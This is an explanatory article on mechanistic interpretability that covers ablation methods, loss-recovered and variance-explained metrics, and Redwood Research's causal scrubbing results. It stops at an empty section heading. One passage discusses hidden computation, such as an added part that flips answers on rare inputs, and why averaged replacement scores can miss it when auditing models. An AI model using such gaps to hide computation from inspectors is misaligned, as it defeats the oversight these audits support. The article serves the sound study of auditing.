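# Measuring how completely a neural network has been explained by running its interpreted replacement

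## What does it mean to replace a network with its explanation?

In machine learning, mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its internal numbers, so nobody has written down the steps the finished network follows. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work of recovering those steps into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. They complain that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, although a description can look convincing and still be wrong.

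One way to test a description of part of a network is to replace that part with the description, or something derived from it, and compare the altered network's outputs with the original's. If the outputs change little, the description has captured most of what that part was doing on the tested inputs. A replacement model is a copy of the network altered in this way, with some components swapped for parts meant to be easier to interpret. The unexplained remainder is whatever the original network computes that the explanation or replacement leaves out.

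### How a transformer works

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

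The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and basically move information from one token's position to another's. Which positions a head takes information from is separate from what it copies. An induction head, for instance, responds to repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", the head raises the probability of "Potter". An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers often think the more abstract processing happens in MLP layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many interpretability experiments, has 12 of these pairs, with 12 attention heads in each.

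After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured a loss of 3.19 nats per token for Pythia 160M, a small language model, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 4% for the correct token.

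Substitution is practical because each attention head and MLP layer adds its own term to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove or replace one term and still run the rest of the network. The same structure makes the results hard to interpret, because one component's output can affect any later component, even many layers away.

### Features and circuits

Neurons and heads are the obvious parts to study, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by spreading each concept over many neurons, as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the network that each stand for one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as hypotheses about the variables a model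 uses, whereas heads and neurons are parts of the architecture. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network. Researchers train it on another network's activations, the vectors that network produces internally as it processes an input. The first layer (the encoder) turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second (the decoder) rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and the difference on a given input is called the reconstruction error.

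A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that transcoders are preferable for some work because a sparse autoencoder rewrites particular activations, and a researcher cannot learn from those alone how the MLP layer turns inputs into outputs in general.

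A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model prefers it to "John" more than 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called Name Mover Heads copies the remaining name to the output.

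### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* shows the reasoning behind substitution. The network takes three numbers. Component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D returns "true" if either check succeeds. Component C and the third number don't affect the answer.

If a researcher explains the network in just those terms, the explanation implies that certain changes won't affect the network's answers. C can take the value it has on any other input. A can take the value it has on (8, 0, 4) while the network processes (5, 6, 7), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. If the explanation includes everything that matters, a network rebuilt from it gives the same answers as the original on every input.

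Now suppose the researcher has found only A and proposes that the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The rebuilt network keeps A and disables B. On (5, 6, 7), both networks return "true". On (2, 6, 7), the original returns "true" but the rebuilt network returns "false". The two disagree whenever the first number is at most 3 and the second is greater than 3. If each number is drawn independently and uniformly from the digits 0 to 9, this happens on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of inputs.

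So a mismatch shows that an explanation is incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still match the network on every test input. If the second number had been 3 or less in every test input, B would never have affected the answer, and the explanation would have scored perfectly with half the network missing.

### What to put in the place of a missing part

To disable B, we have to choose what D receives instead of B's output. Replacing a component's output to remove the information it carries is called ablation, and researchers mostly use one of three versions. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. Resampling ablation sets it to the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

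The choice affects the score even in the toy network. Let "true" be 1 and "false" be 0, and let D return "true" when its two inputs add up to at least one half. The explanation that leaves out B then earns a different error rate under each ablation:

| Ablation of B | What D receives from B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | 24% |
| Mean | 0.6 on every input | 16% |
| Resampling | B's value on a random other input | 19% |

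Under mean ablation, D receives 0.6, a number that B never produces, and the rebuilt network outputs "true" for every input. It does best of the three because "true" is the more common answer.

Ablation scores mix two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson (2024) separate in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Ablation deletes information that later components needed. It can also distort what those components compute, which the paper calls spoofing, either because the substituted value resembles the value for a different input or because it conflicts with everything else the network has computed. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the damage from that constant was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling.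 On this task, then, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations comes from a bad substitute value rather than from lost information.

Researchers have not settled on one version of ablation. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. Redwood Research argues for resampling because "this part does not matter" normally means that the part carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would still work without it. Resampling replaces the component's value with one from another input, which keeps the value in its usual range and removes only its link to the current input. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. But scores based on different ablations are not directly comparable.

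### Subsets, imitations and descriptions

Experiments that all go by the name of replacing a network with its explanation may put quite different things in the network's place.

The most modest replacement keeps a subset of the model's original parts. Wang and colleagues kept the 26 attention heads in their circuit and mean-ablated the other heads. The parts still running in such a test certainly exist in the original model, but a good result only shows where the computation happens, not that anyone understands it. Their circuit also leaves all the MLP layers intact and unexplained, and the model cannot do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first is knocked out.

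A trained imitation goes further, because new parts do the computing. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a trained cross-layer transcoder and left the attention layers unchanged. Each transcoder feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy cases. The new parts are easier to interpret, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism.

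The most demanding substitute is a written description. Paulo and Belrose took a transcoder for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M and had a language model write a short explanation of each of its 32,768 features. In place of the encoder, a second language model estimated how active each feature should be, using only its explanation and the text. The transcoder's decoder then turned those estimates into an output for the layer. Pythia's loss rose about as much as it did when they replaced the layer's output with zeros.

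Paulo and Belrose trace the problem to the number of inactive features that the estimates wrongly mark as active. Only 32 features are active at a time. If the estimates correctly ruled out 99% of the inactive features, they would still mark about 320 as active by mistake, ten times the true number. The real figure was around 80%, which leaves more than 6,000 false positives per token before any correction. Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by forcing the estimates to follow each feature's true distribution of activity, but the correction also turned off many features that should have been active. An explanation such as "words about cooking" can seem right on examples where the feature is active and still be far too vague to compute with. People have occasionally done better by hand in narrow cases. Sharkey and colleagues cite earlier work that replaced the curve-detecting parts of an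 image-recognition network with simple handmade ones.

### Finding one mechanism and ruling out others

A successful substitution is evidence that a mechanism exists and produces much of the behaviour, but it does not show whether other mechanisms exist alongside it. To check that they had not missed any copies of the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the ones they had identified at the same time. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the model's preference for the right name, measured as the gap between the logits of the two names, fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name, had taken over. The model contained something like the OR in the toy network, and an account of the usual route did not include these backup heads.

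Different methods of searching for circuits also produce different results. Li and Subramani applied two automated methods to the same tasks in the same models and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits, as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Part of the disagreement may arise because the methods only estimate the effect of removing each component, but it is still a reason not to treat any single circuit as a complete explanation. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, how closely a circuit or replacement reproduces the original's outputs, from completeness, how much of the relevant computation it captures. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that faithfulness does not guarantee completeness, and that completeness is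 hard to test.

An incomplete explanation is good enough for many scientific purposes. Safety is harder, because the claim of interest is often that a model contains no hidden computation, meaning processing that affects its behaviour on some inputs but is absent from the explanation. Suppose someone adds a part to the toy network that reverses the answer when all three numbers are 7. With random digits, this happens on one in a thousand inputs, so the OR explanation still agrees with the network 99.9% of the time, even though it misses the added computation that an inspector would want to find.

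A list of known mechanisms, however long, cannot support the claim that a model contains nothing hidden unless it comes with some measure of what is left over. Substitution offers such a measure, for example the share of the network's performance that survives the swap, which is why it appeals to people who hope to vouch for a model by examining its internals. The objection is that even a small remainder still contains something. In current replacement models the remainder is a catch-all, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as containing "everything else". Redwood Research says its own test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis and yields arguments that later evidence may overturn. The dispute is over whether better explanations and higher scores would eventually close this gap, or whether no score from running a replacement can justify the claim that nothing is hidden.

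## How is the share of recovered loss calculated?

A replacement model's loss means little on its own. A loss of 3.2 nats per token is close to perfect if the original network's loss is 3.0, and poor if the original's is 1.5. Researchers therefore compare the replacement with the original and with a baseline, a version of the network in which the part under study contributes nothing useful. Loss recovered is the share of the gap between baseline and original that the replacement closes:

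loss recovered = (baseline loss − replacement loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

A replacement that does as well as the original scores 100%, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 0%. Suppose the original's loss is 3.0 nats per token, the replacement's is 3.2 and the baseline's is 10. The replacement recovers 6.8 ÷ 7.0, or 97%. If the baseline's loss were 5, the same replacement would recover 90%, even though its loss would still be 0.2 nats per token higher than the original's.

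The score can also be negative, if the replacement does worse than the baseline, or above 100%, if it does better than the original. Redwood Research, which reports its own results with this score, calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and uses it to help compare losses.

### Choosing a baseline

In work on sparse autoencoders, the usual baseline is zero ablation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) takes the measure from work by Bricken and colleagues and sets the scale so that an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, uses the same formula. Researchers often apply the formula to the residual stream, where setting the activation to zero deletes everything the network has computed up to that layer. The loss then tends to be very high, which pushes the score of every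 reasonable replacement towards 100%.

Mean ablation and resampling ablation usually do less damage, so they give lower scores. Li and Janson's optimal ablation gives the lowest scores because it substitutes the constant that does the least damage. They prove that no other substitute can do better if it carries no information about the current input. Any such substitute is either a constant or a random draw independent of the input. The expected loss from a random draw is an average of the losses from the constants it might produce, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best of those constants.

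A replacement that scores above 0% against optimal ablation must pass on some information about the input, whereas a replacement can score well against zero ablation just by outputting a sensible constant. In practice no formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The constant they find may be slightly worse than the best one.

Their measurements on the Mary-and-John task show how far the choice can move a score. Take a component for which the damage from the four ablations stands in the median ratios they found, and a replacement that does 5% as much damage as zero ablation:

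| Baseline | Damage from the baseline (zero ablation = 100) | Loss recovered by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 100 | 95% |
| Resampling ablation | 63 | 92% |
| Mean ablation | 34 | 85% |
| Optimal ablation | 11 | 55% |

The figures are only an illustration, because medians of separate ratios may not all hold for the same component, and because Li and Janson measured damage against the original network's predictions instead of the correct answers. Still, by these figures, a replacement that did 12% as much damage as zero ablation would score 88% on the usual scale, but below zero if the baseline were the best constant.

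Two further baselines apply to the network's final output instead of an internal part. The shuffled-labels baseline pairs each of the network's outputs with the correct label for another input, picked at random, and computes the loss. This is resampling ablation applied to the whole network. The constant-guess baseline makes the same prediction for every input, based only on how common each label is. This is optimal ablation applied to the whole network, so by Li and Janson's argument its loss can't be higher than the loss from shuffled labels.

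Redwood Research uses shuffled labels as its baseline, though it acknowledges that this is worse than a well-calibrated guess made with no information. It chose this baseline because it wants to explain why a model makes its guesses. Someone with no idea how the model works could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and shuffling the labels gives the loss to expect if that were true.

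### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's work on a small transformer shows what is at stake in this choice. The transformer decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Redwood tested its explanation by causal scrubbing, which swaps internal activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap is harmless. For the most detailed version of the explanation, the results were as follows:

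| | Loss (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% |
| Scrubbed network | 1.22 | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% |

With shuffled labels as the baseline, the scrubbed network recovers (4.30 − 1.22) ÷ (4.30 − 0.0003), or 72% of the loss, the figure Redwood reported. With a constant guess as the baseline, it recovers (0.573 − 1.22) ÷ (0.573 − 0.0003), or about −113%. The second result is negative because the constant guess has less than half the scrubbed network's loss. It always puts the chance of balance at 26%, the share of test strings that are balanced.

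The shuffled baseline is high because the original network is extremely confident. Shuffling pairs about 38% of its outputs with the wrong label. For the overall average loss to reach 4.30, these mismatches must average a loss of about 11 nats, which corresponds to the network assigning the paired label a probability of roughly one in 70,000. A less confident network with the same accuracy would have a much lower shuffled baseline.

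The Redwood researchers themselves pointed out the comparison with a constant and said they should probably have included it in the original write-up. They still think the result is informative. Causal scrubbing swaps in real activations, which keep their normal variation, so the scrubbed network remains nearly as confident as before and each mistake adds a lot to its loss. A constant guess avoids these large losses because it is never that confident. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to a more suitable level of confidence would make it do much better than a constant.

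The accuracy figures support at least part of this. If we keep only the scrubbed network's yes-or-no answers and assign 82% confidence to each, the loss falls from 1.22 to 0.47, below the constant guess's 0.573, and the share recovered against that guess rises from −113% to 18%. A rescaling that also used the differences in the network's confidence might recover more. So the explanation captures something real about how the network tells balanced strings from unbalanced ones. But 72% is a misleading measure of how much, because a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the scrubbed network had a higher loss than the constant guess.

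### How averaging hides errors

The formula has another weakness, whichever baseline is used. Loss recovered compares average losses, so a replacement can have the same average loss as the original while doing worse on some inputs and better on others.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example with a program in place of a trained network. The program receives a list of digits followed by a last number that is either +1 or −1, and its task is to add them all up. It does this correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so it is always wrong by 2. Now suppose a researcher claims that the program ignores the last number. The claim is false. To test it, the researcher replaces the last number with one from another input:

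| What happens to the last number | Share of cases | Original error | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Changes from +1 to −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| Changes from −1 to +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The swap changes the output in half the cases but leaves the average error at 2, which the post calls cancellation. The error with shuffled labels is 6, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss.

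A replacement's errors can cancel out only if the original model does badly on some inputs, because those are the only inputs where the replacement can do better. The parenthesis checker has a loss of 0.0003, so there is almost no room for cancellation. There is a lot of room in language models, since even a good one is uncertain about most of the tokens it predicts. The post recommends being cautious with models that do badly on the task being explained and looking at the loss on individual inputs.

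A related problem arises when the original performs no better than the baseline. In another example from the post, a program should return 1 only if two bits differ, but it returns the first bit. A false hypothesis holds that it returns the second bit. The error is 0.5 with or without the swap, which the post counts as full recovery. But shuffled labels also give 0.5, so the formula strictly divides zero by zero. When the original is only slightly better than the baseline, the denominator is tiny, and small fluctuations in the measured losses can produce almost any percentage.

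Several other ways to compare a replacement with the original are stricter. In a test with two prompts and a vocabulary of two tokens, the original might give the correct token a probability of 0.6 on both prompts, while the replacement gives it 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in average loss | 0 nats |
| Average size of the difference in loss on each prompt | 0.41 nats |
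| Average KL divergence from the original | 0.20 nats |
| Prompts with the same most likely token | 50% |

The average losses are equal because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6, so the replacement recovers 100% of the loss against any baseline worse than the original. Averaging the absolute difference in loss on each prompt reveals the mismatch. This can still miss changes in the probabilities of incorrect tokens, since the loss depends only on the probability of the correct one. KL divergence compares the full set of probabilities. It is never negative, so differences on one prompt can't offset differences on another, and it doesn't require knowing the correct token. Top-token agreement is the easiest measure to understand but also the crudest, because a replacement that lowered the probability of the most likely token from 0.99 to 0.51 would still count as agreeing.

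Several commenters on Redwood's work and on the post asked why anyone would prefer average loss to comparing outputs directly. Redwood Research answers that some of a network's behaviour is noise, and a measure that compares full outputs penalises an explanation for leaving it out. By that measure, even a randomly initialised network would need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting. Explaining why a network performs well on average means explaining its average loss.

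That defence is fair for many purposes, but weak when the question is whether anything is hidden. One commenter on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* extended the argument to a heuristic that is active on some inputs without affecting average performance, calling it another source of noise that an explanation often need not capture. Such a heuristic might be exactly what someone looking for hidden computation needs to find. KL divergence would reflect it if it changed the outputs on the tested inputs, though averaging over many inputs could make the change look negligible.

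### Variance explained

Papers on sparse autoencoders often report a second percentage, variance explained, which is easily confused with loss recovered. It compares activations instead of the network's outputs. Researchers take the squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction, average it over many tokens, and divide by the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. Variance explained is one minus this ratio. An autoencoder that always output the mean activation would score 0%.

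Some papers use a slightly different version. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) divides the variance of the reconstruction error by the variance of the activations. An error that is the same for every token has no variance, so a reconstruction that was always off by one fixed vector would score 100%.

Variance explained takes little compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the network. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether an error matters to the rest of the network. An error in a direction with little variance barely changes the score, even if later layers depend heavily on that direction.

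A high score does not show that the autoencoder has found the right features either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations built from 3,200 known random directions. Two common types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found close matches for only 3 of the directions. This shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, but it doesn't give a typical failure rate, because other designs did far better on the same test and random directions lack the structure of real features.

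Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more basic problem in real language models, where a few enormous activation values can dominate the variance because it depends on squared distances. These values typically occur at certain tokens and help steer attention. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. They call the remaining variance content variance.

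An autoencoder can reconstruct one dominant direction almost perfectly and do poorly on everything else. If *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

total unexplained share = *w* × (unexplained share along the dominant direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained share of the content)

When the error along the dominant direction is close to zero, the first term disappears, and the unexplained share of the content variance is the unexplained share of the total variance divided by 1 − *w*. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, *w* is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. In the other models they tested, standard autoencoders left at least 12% of the content variance unexplained.

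The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Most of the content error remained, so the autoencoders have a limitation that the high scores did not reveal and this remedy does not solve.

The size of the problem varies widely among autoencoders released by other groups. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for its Gemma models, the unexplained share of the content was typically about twice the total unexplained share. For the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the two were nearly equal. Part of the difference comes from how researchers prepare the activations. OpenAI rescales each activation before encoding it. For the same GPT-2 autoencoder, Delisle and Tan found a ratio of content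 error to total error of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

Massive activations probably also inflate loss recovered when it is measured against zero ablation. Setting the residual stream to zero removes these activations, which should raise the baseline loss. An autoencoder that restored little beyond the dominant direction could then get credit for reversing that increase. Delisle and Tan did not test this. Optimal ablation would be a partial safeguard, since a constant could at least restore the average value along the dominant direction.

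### What a report needs to state

To interpret a recovered-loss score, readers need the original, replacement and baseline losses in nats as well as the percentage. With the first two, they can calculate how much the replacement raises the loss per token and recalculate the score with another baseline. They can also convert the gap between those two losses into an equivalent amount of training compute, which they cannot do from the percentage alone.

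The share also depends on the measurement procedure, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes well. Its baseline sets the residual stream to zero at the layer where the autoencoder was trained, and its loss covers every token except padding. The test text consists of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that the autoencoder was not trained on, taken from the Pile, a large public text collection. For a sparse autoencoder, readers also need the average number of active features, because reconstruction gets easier when more features can be active. *SAEBench* treats the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as a necessary but not sufficient test of an autoencoder.

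The choice of tokens can change the result. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the dominant direction's share of the variance in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, so this fix doesn't work for every model.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found a similar problem in experiments that switch off one feature and measure the change in the model's output. Researchers usually measure the change at the token where the feature is most active, but that token can differ between autoencoders. Noël trained six autoencoders for the same model from the same starting weights, so that their features would correspond. On average, the most active token was the same in any two of them for only 13.9% of features. When he measured all six at shared tokens, nearly all of the apparent differences between them in how much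 each feature mattered disappeared. Excluding special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, could also reverse which of two groups of features appeared to have the larger effect. None of the five published papers he checked reported where the measurements were taken.

Finally, a report should give how the results vary across individual inputs, or at least a measure such as KL divergence that doesn't allow errors to cancel. Readers can recalculate the 72% for the parenthesis checker only because Redwood published the losses and accuracies alongside its percentages. But without a breakdown by input, readers can't tell from these averages which strings the explanation gets wrong.

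## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation?

An ordinary circuit test keeps the parts of a network that a researcher considers important and ablates the rest. It can confirm that the circuit contains the right parts, but it doesn't check the researcher's account of what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, goes further by swapping activations inside the circuit as well as outside it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal treatment of such tests, notes that the method intervenes on every connection in the network.

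### Writing the explanation down

Before running the test, a researcher must express the explanation as three parts: a graph of the model's computations, an interpretation graph of the simpler steps that supposedly explain them, and a correspondence that matches each step to a part of the model. For the toy network described earlier, the steps are "is the first number greater than 3?", "is the second number greater than 3?" and "is either answer yes?", which correspond to components A, B and D. Component C has no counterpart, so the explanation treats it as irrelevant.

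The correspondence implies only that A's activations on two inputs are interchangeable whenever the matching step gives the same answer for both. It doesn't specify which activation stands for which answer, so an explanation would also pass if the researcher got A backwards, describing it as a check for whether the first number is 3 or less, and adjusted the final step to match.

Before testing an explanation, researchers can rewrite the model's graph in any equivalent form. For example, they can split an MLP layer's output into an approximation they understand and a remainder they treat as irrelevant. If the remainder carries information the model uses, swapping it between inputs will hurt the model's performance. Redwood Research suggests handling superposition the same way, with one term for each feature and an unexplained error term. This works only if the error is unstructured. If the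 model does something to compensate for the error, the explanation has to describe that too.

### The recursive algorithm

The test starts with a reference input and works backwards from the output. Whenever the network needs an activation, the algorithm finds all the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent for that activation and picks one at random. It then does the same for the activations that feed into it. Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, for which the correct answer is "true". One run might go like this:

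| What the algorithm needs | Which inputs it can use | Input it picks |
|---|---|---|
| D's activation | Any with the answer "true" | (2, 9, 1) |
| A's activation | Any whose first number is at most 3, like (2, 9, 1) | (0, 8, 8) |
| B's activation | Any whose second number is greater than 3, like (2, 9, 1) | (1, 5, 0) |
| C's activation | Any | (3, 3, 6) |
| The numbers A supposedly ignores | Any | (7, 4, 2) |
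| The numbers B supposedly ignores | Any | (9, 1, 3) |

A keeps the 0 from (0, 8, 8) and takes its other two numbers from (7, 4, 2), so it processes (0, 4, 2) and computes that the first number is not greater than 3. B processes (9, 5, 3) and computes that the second number is greater than 3. D combines these results and returns "true", the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), although the network never received any part of that input. The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average loss with the original network's.

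The run includes both kinds of swap that a hypothesis can permit. A, B and D take values from inputs that the interpretation treats as equivalent, while C and the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore can come from any input. Redwood proves that this procedure makes the inputs as random as possible while giving each step of the interpretation the same mix of values it would receive on ordinary data.

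If a researcher leaves B out of the explanation, causal scrubbing amounts to resampling B, which gives the 19% error rate calculated earlier. The procedure can also detect subtler mistakes. Suppose the explanation has all the right parts but describes A as checking whether the first number is greater than 4. A test that only resampled C would miss this mistake. Causal scrubbing treats 4 as interchangeable with 0, 1, 2 and 3, although A responds differently to it. This can change the output when the second number is at most 3 and the first is at most 4, which happens on 20% of inputs. In those cases, the correct answer and the scrubbed network's answer are each "true" one time in five, independently of each other, so they disagree 32% of the time. The overall error rate is therefore 6.4%.

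The recursion takes a lot of computation because it handles each route through the network separately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, since the number of routes grows exponentially. GPT-2 small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, and information can pass through or around each one. That gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes, even without dividing the attention layers into heads.

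### Why Redwood resamples

Resampling tests whether a component carries relevant information about the current input. Redwood Research gives two examples in which other ablations give misleading results about this.

The first concerns a network that predicts a number. One of its modules is irrelevant to the data under study, but the module's average activation is a value it never normally produces, and that value happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation therefore improves performance on data where the network's predictions are usually too low and worsens it where they are usually too high, but neither effect comes from information the module carries.

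In the other example, a network was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. It normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but M3 takes over when M2 is disabled. Setting M2 to zero activates this backup, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 instead gives the network a normal-looking signal from another input, and performance falls.

The second example also shows that resampling does more than delete information. The network does worse partly because M2 now gives it misleading information, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. This is acceptable when checking whether the network uses M2, but it makes the size of the drop a poor measure of how much M2 contributes.

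### Induction heads

Redwood Research tried the method on the induction heads of a small language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the standard account of these heads, when "Harry Potter" appears in a text, a head in the first layer copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds the position where "Harry" is stored as the previous token and copies the token there, "Potter", to its output.

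An attention head uses three kinds of vector to do this. It compares the query from the current position with the key from each position to find matches, and the values contain the information to copy. According to the standard account, the queries and values come from the tokens themselves, and the keys come from the previous-token head in the first layer.

The researchers used web text that ended in tokens after which induction tends to help prediction. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When they gave the model's two induction heads a different text to process and left the other heads alone, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation of the induction heads has to account for this difference of 0.053, and every percentage below is a share of it.

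| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average behaviour of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

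Each part of the standard account scores much higher when tested alone than all three do together. When the researchers tested only the values, for example, the model still had intact queries and keys. The three parts fall short by 49, 21 and 10 points, or 80 in total, so the joint score of 35% is higher than the 20% that simple addition would predict. The standard account lowers the model's loss from 0.213 to about 0.194. Some of the researchers who first described induction heads guessed roughly this result when the Redwood team asked them, so they had presumably seen the standard account as a simplification.

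The refinements restore information that the standard account leaves out. Many first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to rely on this change. Including the average effect of the first-layer heads raised the joint score to 62%. Letting queries and keys use three consecutive tokens raised it to 76%, presumably because the heads respond more strongly when several tokens match.

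The remaining problem was that some heads behave very differently from their average. Three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token wherever they occur, so their attention pattern changes from text to text. The researchers got 91% by running these heads and the previous-token head unaltered, but this leaves the behavior of all four unexplained.

The researchers preferred the version that scored 86%. For the queries, this version treats the three heads as though they attended only to the current token. In the first layer, copies of a token have identical representations, so attending to any of them gives the same output. The test treats the difference between this simple description and the heads' real output as an error term and swaps it freely. For the keys, the version returns to the account based on the last three tokens. It makes more claims and was tested with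 more swaps, so its 86% is better evidence of understanding than the other version's 91%.

Adding a list of special cases for the previous-token head, such as positions after "a", "an" or certain quotation marks, raised the score to 89%. The researchers acknowledged that the result was still not fully specific or fully understandable to people. Their interpretation graphs also left the information at each step unchanged, so the study tested which routes carry useful information but not what that information means.

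### The parenthesis checker

The study of the parenthesis checker did test meanings. The network has three layers with two heads each. Redwood's explanation is that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind. Another head reads from right to left and checks that no open parenthesis lacks a later partner. The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information:

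| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% |
| Also how the two counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| Also how the nesting head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these | 1.22 | 72% |

The combined loss of 1.22 is nearly the sum of 0.53 and 0.68, so errors in the two more detailed accounts seem to accumulate. More specific claims score lower because they permit more swaps, often several layers deep. A single run of the full hypothesis can combine activations from 51 different strings, 42 of which feed the nesting head.

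That head is especially sensitive because a problem at any one position makes a string unbalanced. The hypothesis allows each position's information to come from a separate string, provided the result of the check is the same. If 2% of these substitutes wrongly indicated a problem, 40 positions would produce at least one false alarm 55% of the time. A small error in the description of each position can therefore lower the score a lot, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that the additional claims are mostly wrong.

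### How a wrong explanation can pass

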